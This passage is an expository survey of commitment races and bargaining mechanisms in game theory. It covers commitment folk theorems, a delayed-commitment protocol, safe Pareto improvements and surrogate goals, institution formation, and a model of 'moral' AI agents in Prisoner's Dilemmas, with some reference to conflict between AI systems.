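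This also limits the damage from an honest disagreement. If the large farmer sincerely believes in the other rule and will not back down, they fight about a quarter of the time instead of always. The small farmer gets about 2.5 hectares on average. Always giving in would yield 0.83 hectares more, but it would reward larger demands.

The policy deters only those who take it into account. A rival that committed early because it expected most others to yield will still fight. Its commitment may have been a reasonable bet at the time, so two agents can clash even if both acted sensibly.

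Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, doubts that there is a good solution even in theory. He does not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision rule, and he regards the problem as a fundamental challenge to decision theory. He suggests that everyone may try to win by making the best commitments they can as quickly as they can, or that the result may be a messy mixture of racing and trading.

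Others hope that updateless agents can avoid the race. Such an agent does not need to hurry, because it can later do whatever it would have been best to commit to earlier. If it learns that its rival has thrown out the steering wheel, it can still go straight, because a policy of yielding would have encouraged the rival to throw out the wheel. It can therefore keep thinking without weakening its bargaining position.

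However, two drivers who follow this reasoning can still crash if each starts with a prior that the other will yield. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He had resolved to be updateless himself some years earlier, and he says he is glad he could not actually bind himself to it. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, also treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

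As a more modest precaution, an agent could keep studying bargaining in general but wait until it has a good policy of its own before predicting what its particular rivals will commit to. This reduces the pressure to stop thinking early, but it does not ensure that two agents end up with compatible policies.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The driver without a wheel goes straight whatever the other driver does. A more flexible commitment would depend on what the other side has committed to, but such commitments can be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

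One solution is to make each commitment respond to the other side's commitment instead of the resulting action. For example, a newspaper could accept an advertisement only if it sets a definite price when paired with any other advertisement the paper accepts. "We will match the price printed in our competitor's advertisement" passes this test because the printed price does not depend on anything else.

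They apply the idea to a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Two flexible lawyers work like two copy-only programs, because each turns aggressive if the other spouse switches to a tough lawyer or goes without a lawyer.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a suitable set of commitment devices exists for every game with two players and finitely many options. With these devices, the game's equilibria include every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the other did everything possible to minimize its payoff. A player can always choose to act without a commitment, and the other player's device has no access to the action it has chosen.

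In Chicken, a player can guarantee at least 1 by swerving. A suitable device would therefore be "swerve if the other driver uses this same device, and otherwise go straight". If both drivers use it, they get 3 each, and either would get at most 1 by switching to anything else.

Programs that read each other can achieve similar results, but these devices can achieve more because the players can build a fair lottery into them. Suppose two people want the same indivisible item. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2. Otherwise both get nothing. Each seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, and they sign a contract under which the first person insists and the second yields if the numbers match, with the roles swapped if they differ. A player who picks a number at random has an even chance of getting 3 whatever the other picks, so each can guarantee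 an average of 2.5 without a mediator to toss a coin.

Later work extends the theorem to players with private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers outcomes that give no player a reason to misrepresent what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions. These sometimes make an efficient outcome possible when the ability to reveal information unconditionally does not.

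The theorem shows that good outcomes can be stable, but bad ones can be too. In Chicken, the same set of devices also supports payoffs of 4 for one driver and 1 for the other, so the drivers can still race to establish the outcome they prefer. A driver whose device goes straight against anything but a copy of itself will crash into one who has already thrown out the wheel. Kalai and colleagues accept that players need to coordinate, and they expect that people who can talk before signing will usually sign the same contract. In the preliminary paper *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims the stronger result that a suitably designed protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome. The players would still have to adopt the protocol before any of them commits outside it.

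A driver could commit to going straight unless she learns that her rival has committed to going straight too. But if her rival knows she will back down, the rival has a strong reason to commit, and then gets 4 while she gets 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents who foresee this may prefer to keep their commitments unconditional.

### A compulsory delay

Another proposal is a protocol called Boomerang. Everyone registers commitments with a common system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. Each commitment takes effect only after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it until then.

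In a version with a one-minute delay, Alice registers "I go straight" one second after the start, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Without a delay, they would be certain to crash. Under the protocol, they find out who was first, and then each submits a final decision. Only Bob, whose commitment takes effect later, may make his decision depend on the other's, so he can submit "I withdraw unless Alice withdraws". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves and gets 1 instead of 0.

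The final decisions have to stay secret until the delay is over. If Alice could prove early that she would not withdraw, the drivers would race to provide that proof. Each driver therefore submits a coded fingerprint, which fixes the decision without revealing it, and discloses the decision after the delay. Anyone who learns of a decision before then may cancel the commitment, so Alice would take a risk by showing hers to Bob.

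The delay also leaves time to find a better outcome. If Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, they get 5 in total, but if both swerve they get 6. Bob could offer to swerve and pay Alice 1.5 if she swerves too, which would leave her with 4.5 and him with 1.5. Another rule lets Alice, as the earlier party, make her decision depend on a later offer like this one, so she does not have to give up her position before she knows that Bob is bound.

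Alice still gets more because she committed a second earlier, so the protocol makes the race to commit less dangerous but leaves agents a reason to race. Bob may also refuse to withdraw, hoping that Alice will back down or that others will learn to fear him. The most serious problem is that the protocol works only if agents cannot easily bind themselves outside it. An agent that can do so gains by committing while everyone else waits.

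### Making a failed bargain less costly

Even with these precautions, some commitments will clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy called a *safe Pareto improvement*. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, or at least no worse off, whatever they would have demanded without it. Agents can do this without agreeing on what is fair. They only have to agree to settle conflicting demands in a less destructive way, and to keep bargaining as if conflict were as harmful as before.

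A small example shows why they must not let the reduced damage from fighting affect their demands. Two sides share a resource worth 100, and each can demand 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they get 50 each. If only one demands 60, that side gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both demand 60, they fight a war that leaves each with 10. Demanding 60 is therefore better than demanding 40 only if the other side demands 60 less than a quarter of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side demands 60 exactly a quarter of the time, so one encounter in 16 ends in war and each side averages 47.5.

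Now let them replace the war with a milder contest that leaves each with 30.

| Arrangement | How often each demands 60 | How often they fight | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| War leaves each with 10 | 25% | 6.25% | 47.5 |
| Milder contest, and they adjust their demands | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| Milder contest, with the same demands as before | 25% | 6.25% | 48.75 |

The milder contest helps only if both sides keep to their old demands. If they raise their demands because the risk is lower, they fight four times as often and both end up worse off than under the threat of war. Each side therefore has reason to agree to the change only if it is confident that the other will not use it to demand more.

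One way to arrange this is to adopt a *surrogate goal*. A shopkeeper who expects threats to her shop could make herself care about a cheap ornament as well, so that she is just as likely to give in to a threat to smash it as to a threat to burn down the shop. If smashing the ornament is easier, an extortionist will threaten that instead. He gets paid as often as before, but when she refuses and he carries out the threat, she loses only the ornament.

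The shopkeeper may have to adopt the surrogate goal before she makes any other bargaining commitment. If she first decides how stubborn to be, knowing that later threats will target only the ornament, she has no real stake in avoiding them and may be too stubborn. The extortionist may then refuse to switch targets. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question how strict this requirement is.

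Software agents could also use *renegotiation programs*. Such a program follows its original plan unless the other side runs a renegotiation program too. In that case, both programs make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, each proposes a less harmful way to continue. If the proposals match, both programs adopt them. For example, suppose one side demands half of something, and the other demands 80 per cent and would set off a doomsday device if refused. The two programs could agree to struggle over it without the device. They still have to propose the same alternative, so part of the coordination problem remains.

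The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default but worries that an early commitment could rule them out. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then left nobody to give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

### Will the parties set up a mechanism that helps them all?

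Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body supplies commitment devices or the players create them. If the players create them, each can try to set up the device that suits it best.

Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* studies players who can make binding promises to pay each other depending on what they do. In its main example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each decide whether to contribute to something they both use. They get 2 each if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back, and both contribute.

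But neither wants to make that promise if the other does. Say that the second player has promised 2, and the first promises instead to pay 1.1 for every contribution, whoever makes it. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, become:

| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| First does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first player now does better by not contributing, whatever the second does. The second therefore contributes to get 0.1 instead of nothing, and the first ends up with 2.9 instead of 2. Either player could secure almost 3 this way with a well-chosen promise, but they never have more than 4 to share, so no stable pair of promises leads both to contribute.

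The result depends on the payoffs. In another Prisoner's Dilemma that Jackson and Wilkie consider, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player can again secure about 3 by manipulating the other, but mutual cooperation already gives them that much, so promises can sustain cooperation.

A third party makes agreement easier, even if it has no interest in the outcome. If one of two players promises to pay the other a large sum M if it defects, the other can cancel the commitment by promising to return the money. With three players, the first can promise M to each of the others. To cancel that commitment, one of them would have to promise 2M while receiving only M, so the commitment holds. Two players can therefore use a neutral third party to hold a bond. Jackson and Wilkie also suggest contracts that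 rule out any further contracts between the parties. Both remedies help only if they are in place before anyone makes a one-sided offer.

### Who joins, and who leaves?

Larger groups also have the problem that some members can benefit from a mechanism without submitting to it. Suppose four people have 20 each, and every unit contributed to a common project returns 0.4 to each of the four. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If all four bind themselves to contribute everything, each gets 32. If only three do so, those three get 24 each, which is still better than 20, but the fourth keeps his 20 and also receives 24, for a total of 44, so he would prefer that the others bind themselves without him.

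Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied this problem in theory and in an experiment in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Players could set up an institution with a central authority that punished members who did not contribute. In theory, an institution that covers only part of the group can be stable, such as one with three members. In the experiment, players often set up institutions, which raised both cooperation and the group's earnings. But they were unwilling to set up an institution that let others free-ride, even though standard theory allows for such institutions.

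In the example, the three would each give up 4 by refusing to go ahead. But if the fourth expects them to refuse, he can't expect to get 44 by staying out. He gets 20 outside and 32 inside, so he joins. The players' dislike of free-riders can therefore act as a credible threat that brings everyone into the institution. If he stays out because he wrongly expects the others to go ahead, all four get 20.

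Agents can also accept a commitment and then leave the interaction. Most research on commitment assumes that everyone has to play, as Song and Han (2025) note in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, but their model lets players leave. Two players first decide whether to accept a non-binding commitment, which lowers each player's payoff if both accept. They then cooperate, defect or leave. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If either leaves, both get a fixed amount between 0 and 1. The simulated population has 100 players, who tend to copy those who do better.

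The option to leave made players slightly more willing to accept the commitment, but as soon as the commitment cost anything, cooperation fell almost to zero and most players left. Song and Han then added an institution that rewards players for keeping the commitment. Under a strict rule, it rewards only those who cooperate. When leaving was worth 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to make cooperation the most common behaviour.

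Under a flexible rule, the institution rewarded anyone who did not defect, including those who left. Some players accepted the commitment, collected the reward and left, so the strict rule produced more cooperation. The flexible rule could still produce higher total payoffs when leaving was valuable and there was little money for rewards, because it did not push players into a game they were better off avoiding.

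### A commitment that wears away its own support

Once people adopt a mechanism, it can also change who benefits from it. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who send AI agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each person chooses between an unrestricted agent and a "moral" one that can only cooperate, and the other side can see which one they sent. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but do not want to cooperate with a defector.

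In the paper's numerical example, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Players can't tell who is selfish, so without AI agents, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With visible moral agents, some conditional cooperators cooperate once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

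When 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, the model implies that 70 per cent of them choose the moral agent. The average payoff, excluding the extra satisfaction, is then about 1.31 for conditional cooperators and 2.12 for selfish people, compared with 1 for everybody when nobody has an AI agent. Both groups gain, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit every moral agent they meet.

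Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore decline to a sixth of the population. By then, nobody wants a moral agent any more, everyone defects, and payoffs return to 1. There are fewer conditional cooperators than before the moral agents arrived.

If the other side can tell which agent it faces in only half of cases, the moral agent is less useful. People stop choosing it when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population, so the decline stops earlier. If the restriction fails one time in ten, the moral agent becomes slightly more attractive, because its owner can sometimes choose freely. People then keep using it until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5 per cent.

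The moral agents are easy to exploit because they have to cooperate with anyone. Ao and Wu also let people refuse to play after seeing the other side's agent. In one equilibrium, everyone, including the selfish, sends a moral agent and refuses to play with anyone who does not. Everyone then earns 3, so neither type does better than the other. But in other equilibria selfish people still earn more, sometimes even when conditional cooperators are too rare for anyone to have chosen a moral agent in the original model.
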